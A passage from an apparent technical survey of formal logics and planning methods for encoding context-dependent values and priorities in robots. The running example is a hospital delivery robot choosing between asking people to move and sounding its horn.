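For the robot, the corresponding property is that it never sounds the horn while it believes the theatre is near. The utilities above satisfy this property, but a later change might violate it. Suppose a surgical team adds an "emergency" context that sets delay to −15. Near the theatre, asking then scores −15 and the horn −12, so the robot sounds the horn. A model checker would return this combination. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes related work by Ghosh and Smith, who combine a logic of obligation with formal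 verification and apply it to a drone in changing surroundings.

### Contexts as reasoning modules

In a multi-context system, a "context" is a module with its own language, axioms and inference rules. Fausto Giunchiglia and Luciano Serafini introduced the idea in 1994. Bridge rules connect the modules. If one module derives ψ and another derives φ, a bridge rule may add θ to a third. A designer can then use a logic of probability for beliefs and a different logic for desires.

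Casali, Godo and Sierra (2005), in *Graded BDI Models for Agent Architectures*, build an agent from five modules, for beliefs, desires, intentions, planning and communication. Belief degrees are probabilities, and desire degrees follow the rules of guaranteed possibility. In their example, the agent has to choose a holiday for someone living in Rosario, Argentina. The decision passes through the modules as follows:

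- The desire module contains resting (0.8), seeing new places (0.7) and doing both (0.9). It also rejects travelling more than 1,000 km, to degree 0.9.
- The belief module contains the probability that each of six destinations offers rest and new places. It treats the two as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities to find the chance of both.
- Bridge rules pass these desires and beliefs to the planner. It discards Bariloche and Puerto Madryn because they are too far away.
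- Another bridge rule calculates how strongly to intend each remaining plan, as r × (d + 1 − c) / 2, where r is the probability of success, d the strength of the desire and c the cost on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A final bridge rule sends the plan with the strongest intention to the communication module, which announces it.

For the desire to do both, the results are:

| Destination | Probability of both | Cost | Strength of intention |
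|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrecita | 1 | 0.67 | 0.615 |
| Villa Gesell | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.317 |
| Carlos Paz | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.178 |
| Mar del Plata | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.105 |

The agent chooses Cumbrecita. Casali and colleagues considered only the strongest desire, because the intention grows with d. This can miss the best option, since r also depends on the desire. If Cumbrecita were fully booked, Villa Gesell would have the highest score left in the table. But Carlos Paz offers rest with probability 0.8, and intending only to rest there scores 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.552, well above any of the remaining scores.

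The priorities in this example do not depend on circumstances. Casali and colleagues define desires as ideal preferences that hold whatever the agent currently perceives. A designer can add the dependence with a bridge rule from beliefs to desires. Suppose the robot desires punctuality and courtesy to degree 0.4 each and completely rejects danger. One bridge rule raises punctuality to 0.8 if the robot believes the delivery is urgent, and another raises courtesy to 0.8 if it believes the delivery is routine. If asking and sounding the horn have the same cost, the robot reaches the usual four verdicts.

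The difficulty comes when a routine delivery becomes urgent. A desire of degree 0.8 means "at least 0.8", and bridge rules only add formulas, so courtesy stays at 0.8 and ties with punctuality. The robot needs a way to withdraw the earlier desire. *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, in which Casali, Godo and Sierra present a later version of the framework, describes a similar problem. María wants to go climbing on holiday but then breaks her ankle, so her agent adds a complete rejection of climbing. One of the paper's optional consistency rules lets the agent hold both attitudes at once, but two stricter ones make its desires inconsistent, so it has to drop the old one. The paper leaves the revision process to future work.

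*Reactive Multi-Context Systems* (2016) offers a cleaner solution. Its bridge rules also respond to outside input, and the designer marks whether a rule affects only the current moment or changes what the module stores for the next one. A rule that affects only the current moment could raise the priority of punctuality while the hospital's "urgent" signal lasts, with no change to withdraw afterwards.

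Bridge rules can make a system inconsistent even when each of its modules is consistent, as *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) points out. Suppose the robot adopts the desire to hurry if it believes it will be late, and believes it will be late unless it has the desire to hurry. If it holds the belief, it adopts the desire, which removes the reason for the belief. Without the belief it has no desire to hurry, so the reason for the belief returns. The system therefore has no equilibrium, meaning no set of conclusions that every module can accept given the others. *Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) describes two tools for such cases, a diagnosis, which identifies bridge rules to switch off or make unconditional, and an explanation, which identifies the rules that cause the inconsistency.

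### Contexts as terms

In Context Logic, which H. R. Schmidtke has developed since 2006, formulas are about contexts. *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* (Schmidtke and Coelho, 2022) describes the logic's two layers. The lower layer contains terms, which are combined using intersection (⊓), sum (⊔) and complement (~). The upper layer contains formulas. The basic formula [c ⊑ d] means that c is a subcontext of d, and the usual connectives and quantifiers build larger formulas.

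A single subcontext relation can represent many different orderings, because the designer can restrict it to an aspect x:

x:[a ⊑ b] means [a ⊓ x ⊑ b]

For example, a conference is a subcontext of a convention centre with respect to space, and of a month with respect to time. Each such restriction gives a preorder. The robot's priorities could use an aspect called "rank":

[courtesy ⊓ rank ⊓ urgent ⊑ punctuality]

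[punctuality ⊓ rank ⊓ routine ⊑ courtesy]

The first formula places courtesy at or below punctuality on urgent deliveries, and the second does the reverse on routine ones. Both can be true at once, so the robot doesn't have to update anything when a delivery becomes urgent.

The logic also produces scales. Its simplest reasoner represents each item by a long random string of bits, and an item's position on a scale is the number of its bits that remain after the reasoner processes a description. An item that the description doesn't mention has about half of the remaining bits, which puts it at the average. To process "the horn is loud", the reasoner deletes half of the loudness bits outside the horn's string, which leaves the horn with about 67% of those that remain. For "somewhat loud" it deletes a quarter, which leaves the horn with about 57%, and for "very loud" it deletes three quarters,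 which leaves it with 80%.

The average depends on what else the description contains. Schmidtke and Coelho give the example of a car that is large by students' standards but small in a street scene. This works for courtesy, since a sound that is normal in a loading bay is loud in a ward. It works less well for safety, because if near misses were common in a hospital, another one would count as average.

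Schmidtke and Coelho apply the scales to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. They connect the moral scale to pain and disgust. Both options cause pain to others, so the system places itself lower on the scale after either choice. In their view, this matches the reader's urge to derail the trolley and avoid both outcomes.

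The example shows that the system can recognise a choice with no good option, but not how it should choose. The discussion doesn't derive how far apart the two options are, or say whether the system should take the less bad one. The blocked robot would have the same problem, because asking and sounding the horn each violate something. Making the choice also requires more than the bit-string method for simple statements, because the system needs negation and "or" to represent alternatives, and quantifiers to represent actions and the agents who perform them.

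### Letting the more specific context win

McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *CAVA*, short for Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment, use guards to change the material from which an agent builds arguments. They start from van der Weide and colleagues' perspectives and add a way to handle changing circumstances. The method has four steps:

1. The designer lists the options, the observable features they affect and the values those features influence. Orderings state which feature states are better for each value and which values matter more.
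2. The designer writes contexts, each with conditions and a list of things to add to or remove from this model. A default context has no conditions and always applies.
3. The program merges the active contexts. If two of them conflict, the more specific one wins, meaning the one whose conditions include all the other's and at least one more.
4. The program builds arguments that link an option through a feature to a value, and accepts each argument that attacks all its attackers.

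An option is acceptable in the weaker sense if at least one accepted argument supports it. The stronger sense also requires that, for every accepted argument supporting a rival, an accepted argument based on the same feature and value supports the option.

McKinlay and colleagues illustrate this with a garden sprinkler with two values, keeping the garden watered and saving water. By default, watering matters more, so the sprinkler should turn on. When it rains, the garden gets watered anyway. The rain context includes this fact and removes the priority of watering over saving water. Turning on is then acceptable only in the weaker sense, while staying off is acceptable in the stronger one.

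The example of the blocked robot shows why the rain context has to remove the priority. In CAVA, an argument from a higher value defeats every argument from a lower one, even if the options tie on the higher value. Far from the theatre, asking and sounding the horn are both safe. If safety ranks first, the arguments from safety defeat all those from courtesy and punctuality, so both options are acceptable in the stronger sense and urgency makes no difference. Lexicographic comparison would instead move on to the next value when options tie. To get the same result in CAVA, the designer can keep the safety-first ranking as the default and add two contexts, "far and routine" and "far and urgent", which rank only courtesy and punctuality. The horn is then preferred only on urgent deliveries far from the theatre.

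The sprinkler example is CAVA's only evaluation so far. McKinlay and colleagues prove that the program can always merge the active contexts if one context in every conflicting pair is more specific than the other, but they have not yet implemented the method or tested it with users.

Re-ranking the values may not be enough. Suppose that on an urgent night delivery, consideration for sleeping patients should defeat the argument for the horn, but consideration for visitors should not. If both arguments promote "courtesy", no ranking gives this result, and the designer has to split the value in two. *From Contexts to Values* provides a fast test of whether re-ranking is enough. The designer states which attacks succeed in each context, and a program looks for one assignment of values to arguments that can produce this pattern when only the ranking changes. It gives each argument its own value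 and merges values only when it has to. Such an assignment exists for 55% of randomly generated cases with three arguments and one context, but only 0.003% of those with five arguments and two contexts. Real disputes are less random, so these figures mainly show how restrictive rankings are.

### Overlapping, missing and misperceived contexts

Suppose the hospital adds a context for visiting hours, when courtesy should outrank punctuality, and an urgent delivery arrives during those hours. Dennis and colleagues require contexts that can apply together to give the same value to any utility they both set. If the new context sets annoyance to −5 and the urgent one sets delay to −3, the two contexts pass this check because they set different utilities. Together they make the robot ask, even though nobody decided that visitors should outrank an urgent delivery. The check prevents the order of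 the updates from affecting the result, but it does not detect conflicting priorities, which Dennis and colleagues leave to future work.

CAVA does detect this conflict. Neither context is more specific than the other, so the program cannot merge them. Adding a third context for urgent deliveries in visiting hours would not help, because the original pair would still conflict. The designer has to narrow one of the two, for instance to "urgent and outside visiting hours", which means deciding which value takes priority. In Context Logic, the two rankings together place courtesy and punctuality at the same level. A specific context cannot override a general one there unless the designer excludes the exception from the general rule. In the graded agent, both desires rise to 0.8 and the agent chooses the plan with the lower cost.

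If no context fits, JUNO and CAVA fall back on their defaults, and the graded agent keeps its existing desires. Context Logic's scales place anything unmentioned at the average, a poor assumption about danger. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that rules deserve less weight in situations their makers did not foresee, such as when a park's ban on vehicles would keep out an ambulance. Predictions of consequences deserve less weight when the agent lacks the time or information to make them well.

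In Szabo and Modgil's main example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which a military blockade has made scarce. Saving the insulin seems better only if the blockade lasts, and a small robot with little time cannot reliably predict whether it will. They therefore reduce the weight of the utilitarian verdict on the insulin, for instance by a factor of 0.1, and keep the weight of the verdict on the patient unchanged.

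Adjusting weights separately for each action can make the robot choose an action that every theory scores lower. Suppose a utilitarian theory scores the insulin 10 and the patient 9, a rule-based theory scores them 2 and 1, and each theory starts with a weight of 0.5. After the reduction, the weights for the insulin, rescaled to sum to 1, are about 0.09 for the utilitarian theory and 0.91 for the rule-based one, while the weights for the patient stay at 0.5. The insulin then gets about 2.7 and the patient 5, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories score the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can do this. They see it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a fault. In this example, though, the reversal happens only because the utilitarian scores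 are larger numbers, which is a weak reason to abandon the insulin.

A misperceived context is harder to handle because the robot can reason correctly from it and still act wrongly. JUNO treats anything it does not believe as false. If a sensor fails and the robot has no belief about the theatre, the guard "theatre" is false and the horn counts as safe. If the label on an urgent delivery is missing, the robot treats it as routine. The designer can reverse both errors with cautious defaults, so that the robot assumes the theatre is near unless it believes "far", and a delivery is urgent unless it believes "routine". A missing label may then lead the robot to annoy visitors, but not to delay a patient's blood.

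This does not help if the robot is confidently wrong. The graded agent can at least represent doubt, since a bridge rule could raise the desire for punctuality in proportion to the probability that the delivery is urgent. At a probability of 0.5, the desires for punctuality and courtesy would be equally strong, and the robot would do better to call the ward and ask.

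## Choosing plans whose effects on values unfold over time

So far, the blocked robot has chosen a single action and judged it by the resulting situation. But a delivery takes many actions, and some values depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the robot uses an outside door in winter. It can close the door as soon as it is through, or leave it open and close it on the way back. Both plans end with the blood delivered and the door shut, so they are equal under any value that covers only the final state. Grandi and colleagues therefore write values in a temporal logic, where a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states.

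### Linear temporal logic over finite traces

A state is a possible world at one moment. A history is a finite sequence of states, together with the actions that lead from each state to the next. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) describes histories with four operators:

- Xφ, "next": there is a next state, and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later state, and φ is true at every state before that.
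- Fφ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later state. This is short for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true.
- Gφ, "always": φ is true now and at every later state. This is short for ¬F¬φ.

A history satisfies a value if the value's formula is true at the first state. Safety becomes G¬dangerous. Grandi and colleagues also mention the rule that in cold weather the robot should close external doors immediately after opening them, which a designer can write as:

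G((cold ∧ open) → X¬open)

Because X requires a next state, a plan that stops with the door open in the cold also violates this value. For a value that concerns only the outcome, the designer can write FGφ, which in a finite history means that φ is true in the last state.

The paper's definition of G leaves out the second negation. Taken literally, it would make G¬dangerous true only if the robot were dangerous at every moment, so an engineer should use the standard definition above.

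### The history that a plan generates

To predict what a plan will do, the robot needs an action theory. For each action a and proposition p, the designer writes a condition γ⁺(a, p) under which the action makes p true and a condition γ⁻(a, p) under which it makes p false. If neither condition holds, or both do, p stays as it was. The robot's action theory is short:

| Action | Makes true | Makes false |
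|---|---|---|
| ask | delayed | blocked |
| horn | annoyed; also dangerous, if theatre is true | blocked |
| move | destination, if blocked is false | nothing |

There is also an action called "skip", which changes nothing. Every action has only one possible result, so a plan and a starting state generate exactly one history. This table lists the propositions that are true at each step:

| Plan | Start | After the first action | After moving |
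|---|---|---|---|
| (ask, move), far from theatre | blocked | delayed | delayed, destination |
| (horn, move), far from theatre | blocked | annoyed | annoyed, destination |
| (ask, move), near theatre | blocked, theatre | theatre, delayed | theatre, delayed, destination |
| (horn, move), near theatre | blocked, theatre | theatre, annoyed, dangerous | theatre, annoyed, dangerous, destination |

No action makes "delayed", "annoyed" or "dangerous" false again, so the last state shows whether each was ever true. In the corridor, G¬dangerous is therefore true exactly when "dangerous" is false in the last state, and a designer could do without temporal operators. This doesn't work for the door, because "open" can become true and then false again.

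### Value conflict and minimal contractions

Grandi and colleagues give the robot two levels of values and a set of desires:

- Level 1: G¬dangerous
- Level 2: G¬annoyed
- Desires: F destination and F(destination ∧ ¬delayed)

The robot needs both desires. If it wanted only to arrive without delay, asking and then moving would be no better than standing still, since neither achieves that. Similarly, a designer who treats punctuality as a value could not express it as G¬delayed, because a robot that does nothing satisfies this formula and also satisfies safety and courtesy.

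A set of values conflicts if no plan of any length satisfies all of them. To check for conflict, Grandi and colleagues turn the desires into an extra level of values. The four formulas then conflict, because the robot must either ask or use the horn before it can move.

One response to a conflict is to "temporarily forget" some values until a plan can satisfy the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining set a contraction. Every plan produces one, the set of values it satisfies, so a contraction is useful only if it gives up as little as possible. A contraction is minimal by inclusion if no other contraction keeps all the same values and more, and minimal by counting if no other keeps a larger number. Far from the theatre, asking and sounding the horn each satisfy three of the four formulas, and their contractions are minimal in both senses. Near the theatre, asking still satisfies three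 but the horn only two, so only asking gives a contraction that is minimal by counting, though both are still minimal by inclusion.

Neither measure takes account of how important the values are. If a robot can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", both measures treat the two choices as equally good. This is why the value base needs priority levels. The rule for comparing two plans is:

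π₁ ≼ π₂ if and only if the plans satisfy the same values at every level, or, at the first level where they differ, π₂ satisfies every value that π₁ satisfies and at least one more.

The counting version instead compares the number of satisfied values at each level. The two versions can disagree when a level contains several values. Suppose the hospital puts courtesy and on-time arrival on one level and saving battery charge on the level below. Far from the theatre, asking and using the horn each satisfy a different one of the two upper values. The inclusion rule therefore makes them incomparable, and the robot doesn't consider its battery. Under the counting rule they tie, so the robot chooses the one that saves battery charge.

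### Why the degree of morality should be 2 or 3

With two levels of values, the degree of morality can put the desires in three places:

| Degree | Order of priority | Far from theatre | Near theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safety, courtesy, desires | ask | ask |
| 2 | safety, desires, courtesy | horn | ask |
| 1 | desires, safety, courtesy | horn | horn |

At degree 2, the choice far from the theatre depends on the desires. The robot reaches its destination under both plans, but avoids delay only if it uses the horn. Near the theatre, the desires do not affect the choice, because using the horn violates G¬dangerous.

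At degree 1 the robot sounds the horn even there, so Grandi and colleagues recommend allowing only degrees 2 and 3. The hospital can then let a dispatcher change the degree for each delivery without the risk of urgency overriding safety, at least as the model defines safety.

### How hard it is to notice a dilemma

Comparing two plans the robot already has is in P. A program computes each plan's history one action at a time, evaluates the formulas on it starting from their smallest subformulas, and compares the results level by level.

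Detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete. The proof relates the problem to classical planning, where a program decides whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal. If the designer joins all the values into one formula and makes it the goal, the values conflict exactly when no plan reaches it. Conversely, any planning goal could be a robot's only value, so detecting conflicts is at least as hard as planning. The proof skips a step by treating a temporal formula as an ordinary goal, but the result stands because a program can track what each formula still requires as the plan proceeds. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic (2022)* shows that the translation is polynomial for goals that look back from the end of a plan, much as the robot's "annoyed" and "dangerous" do.

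Recognising a minimal contraction is also PSPACE-complete. The program checks that the remaining values do not conflict, then puts the omitted values back one at a time and checks that each causes a conflict. This runs the conflict test several times but needs only polynomial memory. The problem is at least as hard as detecting conflicts, because a full set of values is a minimal contraction of itself exactly when it has no conflict.

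Grandi and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a better plan of at most k steps exists is PSPACE-complete. They prove hardness by reduction from the problem of reaching a goal within k steps. For the upper bound, they describe a program that goes through all the plans and keeps only two in memory at a time. This assumes that a plan is short enough to store, but in that case the problem is in NP, since a program can quickly check whether a proposed plan is better. The PSPACE result applies when k is so large that a plan may be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. A program can still solve that case in polynomial memory by generating the plan step by step without storing it. A delivery robot's ten-step plans fall under the easier NP case, so a satisfiability solver could do the search.

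To know that it faces a dilemma, though, a robot has to rule out plans of every length, including ones nobody has thought of, such as a detour through the laundry. A program can quickly search the corridor's 64 states, but each added proposition doubles their number. If the robot runs out of time, it can truthfully report that asking was the best plan it compared, but not that every plan would have violated some value. After an accident, investigators would want to know whether any plan could have avoided a violation.

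Planning tools can find such conflicts. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) compute minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together although a plan exists for every smaller subset. They also compute minimal correction sets, which are sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable when removing only some of them would not. Removing one of these sets gives a contraction that is minimal by inclusion. Near the theatre, for example, arriving without delay conflicts separately with safety and with courtesy. The robot can resolve both conflicts by giving up either prompt arrival alone or both safety and courtesy.

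In their system, a planner computes the conflicts, and a language model translates the user's questions and the planner's answers. A parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner learns that it would mean missing the children's sports match. But the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a robot with a large value base would need to choose which ones to mention.

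### Accepting any plan that is good enough

An agent can accept any plan whose effects are good enough instead of looking for the best one. Wyner and colleagues build this idea into STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A STRIPS action has four lists: what must beforehand be true, what must beforehand be false, what the action makes true and what it makes false. Their agent may use an action only if every proposition the action makes true meets the thresholds in the agent's value profile.

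In a hospital version of their example, a robot carrying blood starts in a corridor with a spill on the floor, which is unacceptable under its values. It can mop up the spill before delivering the blood to the ward, or drive past the spill and deliver the blood. Both plans are permitted because neither makes anything unacceptable true, but the second leaves the spill in place. If the robot could also deliver the blood in a way that caused a new spill, the filter would exclude that action. Wyner and colleagues tested the original example in the programming language Prolog, and the program found the same two plans with and without the bad action.

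They also define a stricter filter, under which an action must remove any unacceptable proposition among its preconditions. But driving past the spill also passes this filter, because the spill is not among its preconditions. A designer who wanted the robot to clean up would have to make a clean floor part of the goal.

A more serious problem is that the filter ignores what an action makes false. Suppose the designer describes the theatre as "sterile", and driving through it makes that false. The filter allows the action, although it would reject it if the designer had written "contaminated". The designer therefore has to express every harm as something that becomes true.

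Judging each action separately can also be too strict. A robot whose values reject an open door can never go through one, even if it would close the door at the next step. The LTLf formula for the door allows the robot to go through and then close it. However, judging actions separately lets a program remove the unacceptable ones before it starts planning. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between the remaining plans to future work.

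### Choosing from a library of plans

Many agent programs avoid searching through sequences of actions. A belief-desire-intention agent instead has a library of ready-made plans for each goal and picks one that suits the situation. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) use values to choose among such plans. Their example is a care robot that has to get its user a meal.

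Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The designer labels plans with the changes they cause. Because one choice can affect another, such as which pizzeria to use and how to get there, a constraint solver considers the whole tree of goals and plans at once. It looks for the combination that minimises

Σ salience(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

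where S(v) is the level after the meal and salience measures how much the value matters for the current goal. Because of the square, falling 20 points short of a target counts four times as much as falling 10 short.

In one test, all four targets are 100 and all the values are equally salient. The starting levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the paper's numbers:

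| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, local | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza, multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

The figures for local pizza are averages, because the robot can walk there only in good weather, which has a probability of 50%. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose local pizza, but the frozen meal is clearly best by their formula, so the formula or the numbers in the paper must differ from what they ran. The solver handled 194 variables and 370 constraints in about a quarter of a second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

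The running levels let an agent make up for earlier neglect of a value. After a week of urgent deliveries, the hospital robot's courtesy level would be low, and the robot would become more willing to ask and wait. The same mechanism is dangerous for safety, because any amount above a value's target adds nothing to the total. If months of careful driving had raised safety to 130, with a target of 100, then a blast of the horn near the theatre that cost 30 points would not affect the total. Even without a surplus, gains on other values could outweigh the loss. Grandi and colleagues chose priority levels over numerical weights to stop many lesser values, such as politeness, from overriding safety. They also point out that agent programs need much less computation than planning but cannot guarantee the best action. For example, the robot could not respond well to a blocked corridor if its library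 had no good plan for one.

Newer agents often learn to select plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents (2025)* describes decision trees that estimate a plan's chance of success, reinforcement learning that estimates its reward, and language models that pick the best of several candidates. In *Bridging Values and Behavior (2026)*, a language model receives the agent's value preferences and a set of proposed plans, and is instructed to select the one with the "best trade-off of value gain, cost, and feasibility". Engineers do not have to write numbers for each plan by hand, but this trade-off does not guarantee that safety takes priority, and they cannot prove in advance which plans the model will reject.

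### Degrees of success and uncertain effects

Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is less suited to values that an agent can satisfy to different degrees. One blast of the horn makes G¬annoyed false, and four more blasts do not make the plan any worse with respect to that value. They note that an earlier model by Louise Dennis and colleagues tracks repeated violations, but only for values that concern single actions.

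*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives (2023)* covers both degrees and uncertainty. The designer ranks temporal goals, and the agent minimises its expected dissatisfaction when each action can have several results with known probabilities. Suppose the robot's dissatisfaction is 1 if it arrives on time, 2 if it arrives late and 3 if it never arrives. A plan that is certain to be late then scores 2, and so does one with an even chance of arriving on time or never arriving. The agent treats these plans as equally good, but a surgeon waiting for blood would probably prefer one to the other. Because the agent averages dissatisfaction, its choice depends on the distances between the ranks, which someone has to set.

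Where nobody knows the probabilities, the robot can ask what it is able to guarantee. Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Property Synthesis*, treat the agent's surroundings as an opponent and compute every largest set of LTLf goals that the agent can achieve whatever the opponent does. The result is a strategy, which chooses each action in the light of what has happened so far, instead of a fixed plan. Their program works backwards:

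1. It turns each goal into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards the goal, and combines the machines into one.
2. It pairs each combined state with every set of goals already achieved there.
3. It adds a state and goal set if the agent has a move from that state after which every possible response leads to a pair already on the list.
4. It repeats step 3 until it finds nothing new.

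This avoids solving a separate problem for every subset of goals and was up to a hundred times faster than doing so.

Suppose visitors may ignore the robot's request, while the horn always clears the corridor. Near the theatre, the robot can then guarantee either safety and courtesy or prompt arrival, but it cannot guarantee arriving at all without the horn. If safety comes first, its best guarantee is the same whether it stands still or asks people to move. But most people step aside when asked, so the designer needs a further rule, such as preferring the strategy that achieves more when people cooperate.

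### Planning among other agents

In their 2023 paper, Grandi and colleagues extend the framework to several agents that share one value base. If a central planner controls all the agents, a joint plan still generates a single history, so the earlier rule for comparing plans applies. In their example, a childcare robot, Rob, has toys to share between two children, Adam and Beth. The values, from most to least important, are that each child has a toy at the end, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that both children have the same number of toys. With only one toy, the best Rob can do is give it to one of the children, but if equality came first, Rob would keep it.

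When there is no central planner, an agent has to compare its plans without knowing what the other agents will do. It can judge each plan by its best possible history or by its worst, but both methods may fail to separate good plans from bad ones. In the worst case, Adam blocks every move Rob makes while Beth moves toys around to violate as many values as possible, so all of Rob's plans look equally bad. Judging by the best case fails when several agents share a task such as emptying a bin, because doing nothing looks as good as emptying the bin when another agent might empty it.

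Grandi and colleagues therefore consider whether an agent would be to blame for violating a value. An agent is passively blameworthy if, given what the others do, a different plan of its own would have prevented the violation. It is actively blameworthy if the value was achievable but its plan rules that out whatever the others do. An agent risks passive blame by ignoring the bin, but not by emptying it. If Rob takes a toy from Adam, Rob is actively blameworthy. Detecting either kind of blame is PSPACE-complete, so anticipating blame is as hard as planning. The paper does not yet combine the two kinds into a ranking of plans.

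The shared value base is a strong assumption for a hospital. Wyner and colleagues' approach allows agents to have different values, and two agents can cooperate if every proposition in the states they pass through is acceptable to both. A surgeon who rejects delay and a ward sister who rejects noise would then have no joint plan for the blocked corridor. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) propose judging a system over a series of decisions, so that it can reflect different people's values at different times. The robot could keep quiet for the ward sister on one delivery and hurry for the surgeon on the next. It should protect safety on every delivery, because care taken on one does not help a patient harmed on another.

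## Learning value rules and priorities from cases

Hospital staff can usually tell whether the robot did the right thing on a particular delivery, but they may struggle to state the rule behind their judgment. All the methods described so far need that rule, or the values and priorities behind it, before they can deduce a decision. Inductive inference instead derives a rule from judged cases. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies induction to legal decisions and quotes the logician W. S. Jevons, who called it "the inverse operation of deduction".

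### From judged episodes to a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) automates this step. The designer supplies background knowledge, positive and negative examples, and a list of the propositions that may appear in a rule. The program then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, cover every positive example and no negative ones. A rule covers an example if the example meets all the rule's conditions.

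Suppose a hospital committee has judged four episodes in which the robot sounded its horn:

| Episode | Delivery | Wing | Time | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent | east | night | acceptable |
| 2 | routine | east | day | unacceptable |
| 3 | urgent | west | day | unacceptable |
| 4 | routine | west | day | unacceptable |

The background knowledge is that the theatre is in the west wing, and that the robot is far from the theatre if it is in a different wing. One common method starts with the most general rule and narrows it:

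1. "The horn is acceptable" covers all four episodes, including the three negative ones.
2. "The horn is acceptable if the delivery is urgent" excludes episodes 2 and 4 but still covers episode 3.
3. "The horn is acceptable if the delivery is urgent and the theatre is far" covers only episode 1, so the search stops.

If the theatre later moves to the east wing, the designer changes one fact in the background knowledge and keeps the rule.

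The program could also have returned "the horn is acceptable at night", since that rule fits all four episodes and is shorter, and ILP programs usually prefer short rules. The designer can prevent this by leaving the time of day out of the permitted propositions, or by adding a routine night delivery on which the committee objected to the horn. Leaving out a case can be just as harmful. Without episode 3, "urgent" alone would fit, and the robot would sound its horn beside the theatre.

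### Principles from ethicists' judgments

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that uses inductive logic programming (ILP) to turn ethicists' judgments into a principle for choosing between two actions. The ethicists score each action on duties such as preventing harm, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it. Each judgment gives the program a positive case, which lists how much better or worse the preferred action scores on each duty, and a negative case, made by swapping the two actions.

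GenEth starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle covers no negative cases. If the principle also stops covering a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to cover it.

The blocked robot example would produce a contradiction if ethicists scored both options at 1 or −1 on courtesy and punctuality. On both urgent and routine deliveries, the horn would be two points worse than asking on courtesy and two points better on punctuality. But the ethicists prefer the horn on an urgent delivery far from the theatre, and asking on a routine one. GenEth detects such contradictions, and the ethicists then have to add a feature or widen a scale. Here they could score lateness at −2 when the blood is urgent.

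Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. From six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is better at staying in lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
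- It is at most one point worse on each of staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

The principle fits all six cases but fails in an obvious further case, where a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid them only by leaving its lane. Swerving is preferable by the third condition and staying in lane is preferable by the first, so under the principle each action is preferable to the other. None of the six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding harm, so GenEth did not need to qualify the first condition to fit them. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle does not cover everything a driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine it.

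Five ethicists each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority agreed with the principles on every question. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 (85%). About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so the test mostly measures whether other ethicists share the judgments used to train GenEth.

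ILP can learn from very few cases. Anderson, Anderson and Armen trained an earlier program, MedEthEx, on four cases, and it learned a principle that covered all 18 possible combinations of three medical duties. Four cases were enough partly because people had already reduced each dilemma to three numbers.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, let a customer-service chatbot revise its rules as cases arrive. The trainer first marks an answer as unethical because it promotes a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. From this single case, the program learns that every answer is unethical. Given an acceptable answer with evidence, it then adds the condition "without supporting evidence" to the rule. Two more cases lead to a second rule, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief. Dyoub and colleagues ran the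 program on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations to future work.

Rules like these often have exceptions. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the FOLD family of ILP algorithms, which learn default rules together with their exceptions. The robot's rule could then be "do not sound the horn, except on urgent deliveries far from the theatre", and staff could debate each new exception separately.

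### Learning priorities

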